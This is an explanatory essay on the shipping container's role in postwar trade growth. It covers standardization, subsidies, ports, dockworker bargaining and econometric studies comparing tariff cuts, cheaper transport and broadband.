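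The corner fittings took longer. Sea-Land held the patent on the most practical design, which made it hard to adopt as a national standard. Keith Tantlinger, the engineer who designed it, persuaded Sea-Land, his former employer, to release the patent in January 1963, even though the American committee had rejected the company's 35-foot container length. Then the American version of the fitting failed ISO's strength tests in 1965. In ISO's *Friendship Among Equals*, Vince Grey, who later chaired the committee, recalled executive vice-presidents of major companies sitting at a drawing board to strengthen the design. Buyers could not simply order "an ISO container" until 1967. Orders then rose sharply because companies no longer feared spending heavily on the wrong containers.

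The committee had also drawn up rival sizes for the railways of Western Europe and for the Soviet bloc, but according to Grey, nobody bought containers in those sizes for the new services. Official approval was not enough to make a size succeed, and Sea-Land and Matson had gone ahead without it.

The agreement changed the container's form and probably how fast it spread. Without it, large shipping lines would still have used containers, but most likely in separate networks, with each line tied to its own ports and equipment. If one line had come to dominate, its container might eventually have become the standard, and that could have been Sea-Land's 35-foot box.

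There was far more room to choose the container's dimensions in 1961 than thirty years later. In 1990 only 1.6 percent of the world's dry cargo containers differed from the ISO height and length. American delegates asked for larger boxes in the 1980s, but the attempt failed in the 1990s. Egyedi attributes the failure partly to road rules and partly to what companies and ports had already invested in equipment for the old sizes.

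### Subsidies and regulations that slowed the container

Some government actions had held the container back. A decision by the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways and trucking, had largely stopped container services on American railways in the 1930s. Federal rules also barred trucking companies from owning ships, so McLean had to sell his very profitable truck line in 1955 before he could buy a shipping company.

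Subsidies had a similar effect. Time's *Shipping Better by the Box* put federal support for American shipping at $416 million a year. The government paid 72 cents of every dollar in wages on subsidized ships, so their operators had little reason to cut costs. McLean started on domestic routes, which did not qualify for this support.

The government did not agree on which technology it wanted, either. In 1959 the admiral in charge of military sea transport said he preferred ships that vehicles could drive onto, since about a quarter of the Army's cargo had wheels or tracks. He hoped private shipping lines would build some. If the military had made the decision, American shipping might have developed around these ships instead.

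### The Vietnam War and Japan's plans

Military leaders at first doubted that containers would suit their cargo. After American forces in Vietnam grew rapidly in 1965, McLean argued that containers would solve the supply problem there, and in 1967 he won a Defense Department contract. By 1970, half of the military cargo on critical routes traveled in containers.

The contract covered the round trip. As the military had little to send home, Sea-Land could sell the space on returning ships to other customers. It arranged for the ships to stop in Japan, where manufacturers such as Matsushita and Pioneer wanted to send televisions and stereos to America. The Diff's *Pandora's Shipping Container*, a newsletter review of Levinson's history of the container, calls the war an indirect subsidy for Japanese manufacturers. The review suggests that world history could have been very different if the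 United States had fought in the Congo instead.

The dates suggest a smaller effect. In May 1966, a year before Sea-Land's military service began, a Japanese government team visited the port of Oakland, California, to study its container operations. Japanese shipping lines started negotiating for berths there the same year. Their first containership reached Oakland on 23 September 1968, before Sea-Land's service from Japan, which was planned for early December. Four of the Japanese lines had by then invested about $65 million in ships and containers. The war gave Sea-Land a guaranteed income and showed doubters that the Pacific route could work. It may have sped up the change and made Sea-Land richer, but Japanese exporters would have had containers without it.

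The effect of Japan's own planning is harder to judge. According to The Diff, officials at the trade ministry had already decided that containers were the future. But the shipping lines also risked losing business to Matson, which had received American approval in February 1966 for a Pacific service, so they might have bought containerships without official encouragement. Planning probably helped them enter the market quickly and together.

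Policy may also have affected who profited. Matson complained that the Japanese reserved the most valuable cargo for their own lines and left it "only the bicycles", and it ended the service in 1970. In South Korea, after two years of negotiation, the government let Matson in only if it brought a tractor with every trailer. Matson gave up after six months. Asian governments could not have kept the container out of world trade, but they had much influence over which companies carried the containers.

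### Who paid for the ports

Shipping lines paid for most of the early equipment, because ports such as New York and London were reluctant to spend much on an unproven technology. Sea-Land put cranes on its ships so they could call at ports with no container equipment. Once the service proved profitable, ports competed to build terminals. Because governments ran many of the world's ports, much of the money for these terminals was public.

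The growth of the port of Oakland, for example, involved many public decisions. In 1957 the Federal Maritime Board ended a surcharge that had favored San Francisco for goods sent overland and then shipped to Asia. Congress paid for dredging by the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1962 the port, a city agency, spent $600,000 on facilities for Sea-Land. Four years later a federal job-creation program provided $10.1 million for a much bigger terminal, of which the port had to repay only 40 percent, over 40 years. Earth from the construction of the region's new subway formed part of the land. By 1969 Oakland was the world's second-largest container port by volume, eleven years ahead of its own forecast.

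San Francisco, across the bay, lost much of its cargo. In Britain, London and Liverpool lost their dominance to the container ports of Tilbury and Felixstowe. Public investment thus strongly affected which cities gained and lost.

Public spending on ports probably had little effect on whether the container spread at all. Felixstowe was privately owned, and Sea-Land had shown that a shipping line would install its own cranes if it had to. Dredging is a partial exception, because few companies would have paid alone to deepen a public channel that their competitors could use for free. Without public dredging, the ships would have been smaller or limited to the few ports with naturally deep water.

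### Freight rates and deregulation

A container could pass easily from a truck to a ship, but shippers still paid separately for each form of transport. Regulators and shipping cartels had also traditionally set different rates for different goods. At an American conference that Darker reported on, one executive pointed out that a 40-foot container takes up the same space on a ship whether it holds radios or straw hats. Another had argued for eight years that shipping lines should accept a single door-to-door price, but they always replied that they did not want to lose control of the traffic.

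A 1968 U.S. Senate bill would have made it national policy to let land, sea and air carriers publish joint rates. The main reforms began in 1980, when the Motor Carrier Act made it easier to start a trucking business and set prices, and the Staggers Rail Act let railroads sign private contracts with customers. The Shipping Act of 1984 let shipping lines agree on rates with customers who promised a certain volume of cargo. That year American President Lines began running regular trains that carried containers stacked two high from the Pacific coast to the Midwest.

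Private firms could not have made these changes on their own, because the old rules were law. But 122 countries had already adopted the container by 1983, so American deregulation cannot explain its spread around the world. Deregulation made the container cheaper and more useful inside the United States, especially for goods travelling far inland.

European railways did this without similar deregulation. In 1967, eleven of them, most state-owned, set up a joint company called Intercontainer to carry containers across the continent.

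### Bargaining with the dockworkers

The container saved money largely by reducing the number of workers needed on the docks, and dockworkers could stop its use. In January 1960 the American company Grace Line sent a newly converted containership to Venezuela, where dockworkers refused to unload it. After 18 days they agreed to do so, on the condition that no more containerships would come. Grace Line's two containerships had worked well, but the company had no agreement with the dockworkers to keep using them. It suspended the service and eventually sold both ships to Sea-Land.

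On the US West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had fought labor-saving methods for years. By the late 1950s its leader, Harry Bridges, had concluded that technology was irresistible, but he kept bargaining. He offered to accept machines if the workers received a share of the gains.

The result was the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960. Employers promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years to fund early retirement and a guaranteed income. Regular dockworkers would still receive the equivalent of 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced the available work, but not if a weak economy did. In return, the union gave up rules that forced employers to hire more people than they needed. The labor analyst Ben Seligman estimated that employers accepted a 20 percent rise in labor costs for an 80 percent saving in working hours.

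The deal even led some workers to want faster mechanization. Employers began giving them more and heavier loads, and the union then pressed for it because cranes could take over the hardest work.

The benefits were uneven, though. About 15,000 fully registered members could expect a secure income or a comfortable retirement, but the ports also used some 10,000 casual workers, whom the guarantee did not protect. People who might have become dockworkers later had no say in the negotiations. The agreement did not prevent later strikes either. In 1969 the union struck over who should pack containers, and in 1971 West Coast dockworkers stopped work for about 100 days.

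On the East Coast a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association, took longer to settle. After a strike in the winter of 1962–63, the union and the New York employers agreed to let the U.S. Department of Labor study how many workers each job required. After another strike, the next contract allowed employers to reduce New York work gangs in stages from 20 workers to 17. In exchange, regular dockworkers were guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work. The guarantee later rose to 2,080 hours, a full-time year.

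Levinson notes that these agreements came only after repeated strikes on both coasts. The agreements affected the pace of containerization and the distribution of its gains. It is less clear whether employers would have offered the payments without union pressure. They had good reason to pay something, because a containership that nobody will unload is worth very little. But they would have had no obvious reason to guarantee incomes for years if the workers had been unable to stop the ships.

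A similar dispute continues over automation, meaning cranes and vehicles that need no driver. In October 2024 about 45,000 East and Gulf Coast dockworkers went on strike for three days. The contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until September 2030, raises wages by 62 percent over six years, and keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce partly automated equipment only if they agree with the union on staffing, and the contract links new cranes to additional jobs.

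West Coast dockworkers chose differently in 2008, when they accepted employers' right to automate in their contract. Several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since installed driverless equipment. Manufacturers sell the same machines to ports on both coasts, so the contracts explain a good part of the difference, although the Californian terminals also handle enough cargo to recover such a large investment more easily.

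## Tariff cuts against cheaper transport: what the studies found

Governments were cutting tariffs while ports were installing container cranes. Many of these cuts came from negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that took effect in 1948 and was succeeded by the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. From 1950 through 2001, world trade grew by 6.3 percent a year and world output by 3.8 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2003), which means trade grew about 22-fold and output almost sevenfold. The timing alone can't show whether tariff cuts or containers did more to make trade outgrow output.

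### Krugman's political explanation

According to the economists' view that Krugman described in 1995, railways, steamships and the telegraph had already made a global economy possible by 1913, and later inventions improved on them only slightly. Politics destroyed that economy between the wars, and the gradual return to freer trade rebuilt it. Transport and communications were better in 1950 than in 1913, yet trade was a smaller share of output. Since much of the later growth in trade only restored its old share of output, Krugman found it hard to see technology as the dominant cause.

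His figures for individual countries fit this account. The United States and Germany had high tariffs before the First World War, and both traded a larger share of their output in 1987 than in 1913. Britain already had free trade in 1913, and its share fell from 27.7 percent that year to 21.1 percent in 1987. If better transport had been the main cause, Britain's share should have risen too.

Krugman also gave technology some credit. A telegraph could carry a price, but not detailed production plans or a factory's explanation of why they would not work. Passenger jets, cheap telephone calls and fax machines let head offices and factories exchange these details, which helped firms divide production among distant countries. He added in a footnote that technology had probably raised the potential for trade between the wars, but politics kept that trade from happening. When governments later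 removed the barriers, trade could also benefit from these earlier inventions, so part of its recovery after 1950 was due to both policy and technology.

Technology can also reduce trade's share of output. Productivity has grown faster in making goods than in providing services, so services have become relatively expensive and take up more of the economy. Because most services were hard to trade in 1995, a growing part of output was hard to trade, even as trading goods became easier.

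Trade may also have grown because economies became more equal in size, which raises trade's share of output in the simple gravity equation. Krugman's figures suggest that this effect was small. In his version of the equation, world trade's share of output is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the countries' squared shares of world output. That sum fell from 0.130 in 1960 to 0.104 in 1993, which would raise trade's share by only 3 percent. By comparison, the average trade share of the OECD countries rose by almost half between 1960 and 1990, from 12.5 to 18.6 percent.

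If governments caused most of the growth by removing barriers, they could presumably put the barriers back. Krugman thought economists therefore tended, at least implicitly, to regard globalization as reversible. Journalists who saw technology as an irresistible force did not regard it that way.

### Baier and Bergstrand's division of the growth

Krugman argued from timing but did not estimate how much each cause contributed. Baier and Bergstrand (2001), in *The growth of world trade*, estimated this for trade among 16 rich countries between the late 1950s and the late 1980s. They used a gravity equation to separate the effects of income growth, income convergence, lower tariffs and cheaper transport.

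| Cause | Share of average trade growth |
|---|---|
| Income growth | about 67% |
| Tariff cuts | about 25% |
| Cheaper transport | about 8% |
| Income convergence | almost none |

Tariff cuts and cheaper transport together explain 33 percent of trade growth, which agrees with the estimate by Jacks, Meissner and Novy that lower trade costs explain a third of trade growth after 1950. Tariff cuts and free-trade agreements account for 75 percent of the growth of trade relative to income, and cheaper transport accounts for the other 25 percent. The University of Notre Dame (2001), where both researchers worked, announced the result as a victory for the economists over the journalists.

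This is the best-known evidence against Froman's claim about the container, at least for trade among rich countries before 1990. It doesn't cover broadband, which came later. The choice of countries and years may also have made tariffs look more important than they were. Six Western European countries formed a common market in 1958 and later abolished the tariffs between them, and goods traded between neighbors need less transport than goods from Asia.

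Montero (2017), in *The Growth of World Trade*, tested whether a few unusual observations had driven Baier and Bergstrand's result. Her estimates supported their general conclusions, but she found that the outliers had led them to overstate the effect of trade liberalization and understate that of income growth.

A more serious difficulty is that they measured transport costs by comparing the value of imports on leaving the exporting country with their value on arrival. If a shipment is worth 100 dollars at the port of origin and 108 dollars at the destination, the 8 dollar difference should be the cost of freight and insurance. Dean and Sebastia-Barriel's 2004 Bank of England article, *Why has world trade grown faster than world output?*, used the same kind of data for ten rich countries and found that freight and insurance fell from about 8 percent of import costs in 1970 to about 3 percent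 in 2002. Part of this fall could have come from lighter goods or more trade with nearby countries rather than from better transport.

Baier and Bergstrand also had only one transport cost index per country, covering its trade with the rest of the world, and no figures for individual pairs of countries. In their index, Austria's transport costs rose between 1958 and 1986. Bernhofen and colleagues found this implausible because Austria had opened railway container terminals in 1968 that connected it to Europe's main container ports. If the index misses improvements like this, the 8 percent attributed to transport is too low.

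### Why freight rates did not fall as expected

In a 2007 survey that Bernhofen and colleagues discuss, the economist David Hummels found that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, after containers had come into use. His data on American trade showed that containers lowered freight costs, but that rising oil prices in the 1970s reduced the savings. A 2008 study by Bruce Blonigen and Wesley Wilson, which Bernhofen and colleagues also cite, found an even smaller effect on price, with a 1 percent increase in the containerized share of trade cutting shipping costs by only 0.05 percent.

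Without containers, shippers would have paid for slow loading as well as expensive fuel. Actual freight rates reflect both the rise in fuel prices and the switch to containers, so measuring the container's effect requires estimating how high rates would have been without it.

Freight rates also leave out improvements in service, such as faster and more reliable delivery, which Hummels suggested might be the real gains from containers. In *Trade Costs*, a survey of research on rich countries, Anderson and van Wincoop (2004) estimated that time in transit acts like a 9 percent tax on goods, while freight charges add about 11 percent. A ship that arrives in half the time can therefore make trade cheaper even if the freight rate stays the same.

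Average freight costs can rise even when transport gets cheaper, because the average covers only goods that people ship. Average tariffs have the same problem. Suppose freight adds 5 percent to the price of a radio and 40 percent to that of a sofa, so only radios are worth exporting. Average freight is then 5 percent. If freight falls to 3 percent for radios and 20 percent for sofas, and exporters ship equal values of both, the average rises to 11.5 percent, more than double what it was, although both goods are cheaper to ship.

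Even together, tariffs and freight costs seem to have fallen too little to explain the growth of trade. Bridgman found in *Market Entry and Trade Weighted Import Costs* that these costs declined only a relatively small amount for American imports between 1974 and 2006. They hardly fell in the 2000s, yet trade kept growing until the recession at the end of the decade. Either the measured costs left out something important, or trade had become more sensitive to costs.

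### Yi's explanation for the large effect of small tariff cuts

The economist Kei-Mu Yi argued in *Can Vertical Specialization Explain the Growth of World Trade?* (2000; final version 2003) that trade had become more sensitive to tariffs. He began with two puzzles. First, tariffs had fallen by only about 11 percentage points since the early 1960s, and standard models could produce the growth of trade from so small a cut only by assuming that buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods far more readily than the evidence suggests. Second, tariffs fell more before the mid-1980s than after, while trade grew more after.

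His answer was vertical specialization. Suppose a product is made in four stages, each adding 25 dollars of value, and it crosses a border after every stage, with the last crossing taking it to the customer. Each country charges a tariff on the full value of the product when it arrives.

| Tariff at each border | Final cost, four border crossings | Final cost, made in one country and exported once |
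|---|---|---|
| 20% | $161.04 | $120.00 |
| 10% | $127.63 | $110.00 |
| 5% | $113.14 | $105.00 |

Cutting the tariff from 10 to 5 percent saves 5 dollars on the product that crosses one border, but over 14 dollars on the product that crosses four. At each border, the tariff applies to the full price, which includes the value added in earlier stages and the tariffs already paid.

The example also shows why trade might respond late to tariff cuts. Suppose a firm's only alternative is to make the whole product in the customer's country for 120 dollars. It will do that at a tariff of 20 or 10 percent, but at 5 percent it saves money by spreading production over several countries. The cut from 20 to 10 percent creates no trade, while the smaller cut from 10 to 5 percent creates about 263 dollars of recorded exports for a product that contains 100 dollars of work.

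With this mechanism, Yi's model could explain over 50 percent of the growth of trade. Another version of the paper, also from 2000, put the figure at about 70 percent, so the result depends a good deal on the model's design. In 2012, Ma and Van Assche still described the empirical support for Yi's claim as remarkably scant in *The Role of Trade Costs in Global Production Networks*.

Baier and Bergstrand left this mechanism out because their model covers only finished goods, but they acknowledged that it might be another source of trade growth. Including it does not necessarily favor tariffs over transport as the explanation. Hummels, Ishii and Yi pointed out in *The Nature and Growth of Vertical Specialization in World Trade* (1999) that firms pay both tariffs and transport costs again each time an unfinished product crosses a border. In the example, a 5 percent saving on freight at every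 border would matter about as much as the tariff cut. Hummels, Ishii and Yi estimated that vertical specialization accounted for up to 30 percent of world exports.

Firms also need a way to coordinate these stages. Low tariffs do little for a car maker whose parts arrive weeks late or built to the wrong plan. A model can show how much trade tariff cuts could produce once firms can split up production, but some of that trade may be due to the containers and telephones that made this possible.

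### Measuring the container's effect on trade

Bernhofen and colleagues estimated the container's effect from trade data rather than freight rates. The data cover 157 countries and about 500 categories of goods from 1962 to 1990. For each pair of countries, they defined a variable that is 0 until both countries can handle containers at a port or railway terminal, and 1 from then on. For example, Britain opened its first container facilities in 1966 and Japan in 1969, so the variable for that pair becomes 1 in 1969.

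They then compared changes in trade over periods of mostly five years. A simplified version of their equation is:

change in log trade = a × C + b × (C × P) + c × T + other terms

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is 1 if the two countries became able to trade by container during the period, and 0 otherwise.
- P is 1 for goods suited to containers and 0 for other goods.
- T stands for two similar variables, one for joining a free-trade agreement with each other and one for both being members of GATT.
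- a measures the growth in trade when a pair adopts containers, b the additional growth for suitable goods, and c the effect of the trade policy variables.

The other terms remove changes that affect all of a country's trade or all trade in a product. The estimated effect of containers therefore excludes a general boom in Japan's exports or a worldwide rise in television purchases. The equation also includes earlier adoptions of containers, to capture effects that take up to 15 years to appear.

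Among 22 rich countries, adoption raised log trade by 0.987, 0.842 and 0.766 in three successive periods, or 2.595 in all. This made trade about 13.4 times (e^2.595) as large as it would otherwise have been, an increase of 1,240 percent.

| Estimated effect on trade | 22 rich countries | All 157 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners adopt containers, after 15 years | +1,240% | +900% |
| Additional effect for goods suited to containers | +17.4% | +14.1% |
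| Free-trade agreement between the partners, after 15 years | +68% | +61% |
| Both partners in GATT, after 15 years | +194% | +55% |

The 61 and 55 percent follow from the coefficients for all countries in the same way, counting only the statistically significant ones.

In the larger sample, the container's initial effect was stronger but faded sooner. Bernhofen and colleagues thought many developing countries lacked the factories, roads and railways to make full use of containers.

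### Why the largest estimates need caution

The figures of 1,240 and 900 percent are causal effects only if trade between pairs of countries with containers would otherwise have grown like trade between pairs without them. But countries did not adopt containers at random. Those whose trade with each other was already growing quickly had more reason to build container ports, so the estimates may include growth that began before containers were adopted.

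Bernhofen and colleagues tested whether growing trade led countries to adopt containers by looking at trade just before adoption. In the sample of all countries, log trade was already growing by an extra 0.302 (35 percent) between pairs of countries that were about to adopt containers. They concluded that adoption was partly a response to growing trade, so the 900 percent figure is a strong correlation but not necessarily an effect of containers.

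The results for rich countries passed this test in the main calculation but not in every variation. In some variations, trade between future adopters had been growing significantly more slowly beforehand. The researchers therefore advised caution about attributing the additional trade to the container.

The studies also had few rich countries to compare. In 1967 only the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had container facilities, so 6 of the 231 possible pairs of countries could trade by container. By 1972 every other rich country except Iceland had them too. Almost all the pairs therefore adopted containers within the same five years, and the differences in timing are too small to give much basis for estimating an effect.

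The percentages also don't apply to world trade as a whole, which grew roughly sevenfold in real terms from all causes between the early 1960s and 1990, much less than 13.4-fold. The estimates are averages over many small flows, such as one country's trade with another in a single type of product. Half of these flows were worth less than about $78,000, and a small flow can grow tenfold without adding much to the total. Some of the growth may also have been trade that moved from partners without containers to partners with them.

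Comparing products avoids part of the problem. If Britain and Japan were becoming closer trading partners for reasons unrelated to containers, their trade in goods that did not fit into containers would probably also have risen. The comparison used the German engineers' 1968 list of goods suitable for containers. Before adoption, trade in these goods had grown no faster than trade in other goods, which makes a causal reading of the 17.4 and 14.1 percent figures more convincing.

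These smaller figures depend on the engineers' list of suitable goods. By 2003, shippers were using containers for some goods that the engineers had considered unsuitable. When Bernhofen and colleagues removed such goods from the comparison group, the estimated effect among rich countries rose to 85 percent after ten years. But this larger figure is less reliable, because in that version there was some sign that trade in suitable goods was already growing faster before countries adopted containers.

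The comparison between products is more credible than the comparison between pairs, but it measures a narrower effect. Containers relieved congested ports and encouraged investment in railways, which could have helped exporters of steel and machinery too. Comparing one group of goods with the other cancels out any benefit common to both. The 17.4 percent figure therefore likely misses part of the container's effect, while the 1,240 percent figure probably includes growth that had other causes.

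By 2009, Krugman had come to give the container much more credit. In a lecture that year, which Bernhofen and colleagues quote, he said that steamships and railways had long made it cheap to move goods over long distances, and that the bottleneck was loading and unloading the ships. He saw "a really strong case" that the container explained what had happened to world trade.

### Containers compared with trade agreements and GATT

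In the comparison by timing, the container had a much larger effect than either kind of trade policy. Joining GATT raised trade among rich countries by less than a sixth as much, and a free-trade agreement raised it by still less. With the 17.4 percent estimate from the comparison between products, the order reverses, and the estimate for GATT is about eleven times the estimate for the container. Neither ranking is reliable, because the first uses the container estimate that is most likely to be too high, and the second compares the total effect of a policy with only part of the container's effect.

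The effect of trade policy is also hard to estimate. Trade between rich countries had already grown by an additional 14 percent in the period before they signed a free-trade agreement. Firms may have been preparing for the agreement, or governments may have chosen partners with whom trade was already growing. In the second case, the agreement was as much a response to globalization as a cause of it.

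The 194 percent estimate for GATT among rich countries also comes from only five of the 22 countries: Portugal, Spain, Switzerland, Ireland and Iceland, which joined between 1962 and 1968. The other 17 were already members before 1962, when the data begin. It is hard to know whether the estimate applies to the United States or Japan.

More importantly, the GATT variable does not measure the size of tariffs, so it stayed at 1 when existing members agreed to further tariff cuts, as they did several times in these years. The equation therefore leaves out most of GATT's contribution and can't be used to estimate how much the tariff cuts increased trade.

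GATT membership and liberal trade policy did not always go together either. The estimate for all countries is only 55 percent, which may mean that membership changed policy less in poorer countries. Krugman thought in 1995 that the most important recent steps toward free trade were those developing countries had taken on their own, outside GATT negotiations, by giving up policies of replacing imports with domestic products. These were changes in trade policy, but they would not show up as an effect of joining GATT.

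Studying actual tariff changes solves some of these problems but creates another. If imports surge, domestic producers may lobby for protection and get a higher tariff. High tariffs then appear alongside high imports, so a simple comparison understates how much tariffs reduce trade. *The long and short run of trade elasticities* (2023) avoids this by using a WTO rule that generally requires a country to charge all members the same tariff. If the United States raised a tariff because of a surge from one large supplier, small exporters of the same product would have to pay it too. Those exporters did not cause the increase, so the change in their trade is better evidence of the tariff's effect.

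### Trade costs outside tariffs and freight

Anderson and van Wincoop estimated the main trade costs for a typical rich country in the early 2000s, expressing each as an equivalent tax on the goods. They called their breakdown of border costs extremely rough.

| Cost | Equivalent tax |
|---|---|
| Freight and time in transit | 21% |
| Tariffs, quotas and similar barriers | 8% |
| Different languages | 7% |
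| Different currencies | 14% |
| Lack of information | 6% |
| Security | 3% |
| Wholesale and retail distribution | 55% |

These costs multiply, so a product that costs 100 dollars to make ends up costing about 270. Excluding distribution costs, which also apply to domestic goods, trading internationally adds about 74 percent.

The 8 percent for trade policy measures the barriers that remained after decades of tariff cuts, so its small size does not show that trade policy had mattered little. If governments had abolished every tariff, the table would show a cost of zero, however much trade the cuts had created.

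Anderson and van Wincoop argued that tariffs and quotas mattered less than other policies, such as building transport infrastructure, enforcing contracts and regulating business. A comparison of tariffs with freight rates misses much of the effect of these policies or counts it as technology. For example, when a government deepens a harbor and larger ships lower the freight rate, the saving appears as cheaper transport.

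National borders greatly reduce trade even where tariffs are low. Krugman described John McCallum's study of trade in 1988, before the free-trade agreement between Canada and the United States. Ontario sold more than three times as much to British Columbia, with 3 million people, as to California, with almost 30 million. After adjusting for size and distance, McCallum found that Canadian provinces traded about twenty times as much with each other as with American states, although tariffs were already very low and most people on both sides spoke English. Krugman inferred that governments could still increase trade considerably by making their laws and institutions more alike.

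Data on trade policy are also poor. The main international database covered 121 countries in 1999, but only 17.4 percent of them had reported at least some figures for tariffs, other trade barriers and trade itself. Anderson and van Wincoop called the state of the data "a scandal and a puzzle". Quotas are especially hard to include. Quotas and similar barriers covered 71 percent of American textile and clothing products, with effects equivalent to tariffs of 5 to 33 percent. A study of tariffs alone would miss these barriers and the effect of removing them.

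### Why "mainly" may have no single answer

Better data would not necessarily show whether tariff cuts or cheaper transport was the main cause, because the effect of each can depend on the other. The imported shirt, for example, sold only once both tariffs and freight costs had fallen.

Suppose a country's tariff falls from 40 percent to 5 percent, and the amount freight adds to the cost of its imports falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. Suppose also that trade is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the total cost, so halving the cost makes trade 2^5, or 32, times as large.

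- If only the tariff falls, trade becomes (1.40 ÷ 1.05)^5, or about 4.21 times as large. This is an increase of 321.4 percent.
- If only freight falls, trade becomes (1.30 ÷ 1.10)^5, or about 2.31 times as large, an increase of 130.5 percent.
- If both fall, trade becomes 4.21 × 2.31, or about 9.72 times as large, an increase of 871.5 percent.

The two separate increases add up to 451.9 percentage points. The other 419.6 points, almost half of the total, appear only when both costs fall. They can't be attributed to either cause alone, because the second change applies to trade that the first has already enlarged.

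One could try to solve this by following the order of events, but the answer then depends on which came first.

| Order of the changes | Points credited to the tariff cut | Points credited to cheaper freight |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff falls first | 321.4 (37%) | 550.1 (63%) |
| Freight falls first | 741.0 (85%) | 130.5 (15%) |

Both rows have the same costs and the same final amount of trade, but freight is the main cause in the first and the tariff is the main cause in the second. Freight and tariffs both changed gradually over several decades in the second half of the twentieth century, so there is no clear historical order either.

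Using logarithms gives a single answer, because they turn multiplication into addition. On that basis, the tariff cut gets 63 percent of the credit and cheaper freight gets 37 percent, whichever change is counted first. This is a reasonable convention for comparing how much each change reduced the cost proportionally, but it doesn't show how much trade there would have been without one of them. Without the tariff cut, trade would have grown by 130.5 percent instead of 871.5 percent, so the cut was necessary for 85 percent of the growth. Cheaper freight was likewise necessary for 63 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because much of the growth needed both changes.

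The overlap is larger when trade responds more strongly to cost. With a power of 2 instead of 5, the combined increase is 148 percent, and only about 31 percentage points of it need both changes. Vertical specialization makes the overlap larger, since a firm may not divide production among countries until tariffs and freight costs are both low.

Bernhofen and colleagues checked whether containers raised trade by a larger percentage between countries that also had a trade agreement, and found no significant difference. The overlap of 419.6 points remains, because the example that produced it already assumes that each change has the same percentage effect with or without the other.

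Baier and Bergstrand's ratio of three to one is therefore a useful estimate of how much tariffs and measured freight contributed under their model. It does not mean that three quarters of the growth would have happened without cheaper transport. Froman's claim has the same difficulty, because even if the container contributed more than trade policy, much of its effect may have depended on low tariffs.

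Whether globalization can be reversed is an easier question, because governments can undo much of the growth in trade even if technology caused most of it. In the example, if the government restores the 40 percent tariff after both costs have fallen, trade falls by 76 percent even though freight is still cheap.

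## Broadband and trade in services since the 1990s

Froman also claims that broadband dispersed services around the world as the container had dispersed factories. Baier and Bergstrand's data end in the late 1980s and the container data end in 1990, before firms had broadband, so neither can be used to test this claim. Later studies can, but the best of them measure trade in goods, and there is less evidence on services.

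### How a fast connection lowers trade costs

Broadband lowers the trade costs that come from a lack of information. A buyer can look for suppliers in countries nobody from the firm has visited, compare their prices, send them designs and check on their factories by video. Earlier modems ran at up to 56 kilobits a second, and the first French broadband connections ran at 512. A 10-megabyte technical drawing took about 24 minutes to download at the old speed and less than 3 at the new one.

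Many of these savings come from costs that a firm pays once per supplier, however much it orders. Suppose it costs 10,000 dollars to find and check a foreign supplier whose parts are 2 dollars cheaper than local ones. A firm that needs 4,000 parts would save only 8,000 dollars, so it buys locally. If the internet cuts the search cost to 5,000 dollars, the firm starts to import. A firm that needs 20,000 parts was already importing, and the lower search cost gives it no reason to order more.

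A broadband connection can also deliver the service itself. A programmer can send software to a customer abroad, a call center can answer questions from customers on another continent, and an accountant can keep a foreign company's books. Without a good connection, someone would often have had to travel.

### Broadband came after most of the growth in goods trade

Broadband can't explain the first four decades of postwar growth in goods trade. By Krugman's figures, goods exports more than doubled as a share of world output between 1950 and 1993, when hardly anyone had broadband. In 2000 only a few major French cities had it, and fast submarine cables reached much of the African coast around 2010.

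Broadband could have contributed to the trade boom that followed. The imports of high-income countries rose from 43 to 61 percent of their output between 1995 and 2008 (Mayer, Malgouyres and Mazet-Sonilhac, 2019, *Technology-Induced Trade Shocks?*). Connections kept getting faster after 2008, but world trade grew more slowly than output. If broadband was still lowering trade costs, other things were holding trade back.

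Economists began to study the internet's effect on trade when most users still had slow connections. Caroline Freund and Diana Weinhold found in 2004 that, in the late 1990s, exports grew faster in countries where the number of web hosts grew faster. This suggested that the internet helped trade, but a country whose exports are growing quickly also has more reason to go online. So later researchers looked for places where the date of connection had little to do with trade.

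### French firms and their imports

France was such a case because broadband arrived there town by town. It ran over existing telephone lines, but France Télécom, the national telephone company, first had to install new equipment in each local exchange. Upgrading the country's exchanges, about 17,000 in all, took from 1999 to 2007.

Mayer and colleagues combined the date of each upgrade with customs records for firms that operated in a single city or town, covering 26,372 of these places from 1997 to 2007. They compared how a place's imports changed after broadband arrived with imports in other places in the same *département* (a French administrative district) that were connected at other times. France Télécom mostly gave priority to densely populated areas. Once the researchers accounted for density, earlier import growth barely predicted when a place would get broadband.

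Five years after broadband arrived, imports were about 25 percent higher than they would have been without it. The estimate falls to 16 percent without an adjustment for population density, so its size depends on how one accounts for differences between town and country. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect, because when the researchers randomly reassigned the connection dates within each *département* 2,000 times, only about one trial gave an effect as large as the estimated one.

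Firms bought a wider range of products from more countries, rather than more of each product from each country, and the number of importing firms rose by about 6 percent. This pattern is what one would expect if broadband mainly made it easier to find and deal with new suppliers. Firms' sales also rose, by about 5 percent, but imports grew faster, so the firms' growth does not fully explain the increase in imports.

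Total French imports grew by 91 percent in real terms between 1997 and 2007. Broadband would account for about a sixth of that growth (15 percentage points) if only single-city firms responded to it, and about two fifths (37 points) if all firms responded equally. Mayer and colleagues thought the higher figure was probably too high, since large firms had other ways of dealing with foreign suppliers.

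This is a substantial effect for one technology in ten years, although most of the growth had other causes. Like the comparison between products used to study the container, this method misses shared benefits. For example, better connections among foreign suppliers would have helped buyers all over France.

The estimate also does not separate the effect of broadband from that of trade policy. China joined the WTO during the same years, and ten countries, most of them in Eastern Europe, joined the European Union. The estimated effect of broadband was larger for imports from China and Eastern Europe than for others, although the differences were not statistically significant. A French firm that found a Polish supplier online also benefited from the absence of a tariff. As with freight and tariffs, some of the trade probably needed both broadband and lower trade barriers.

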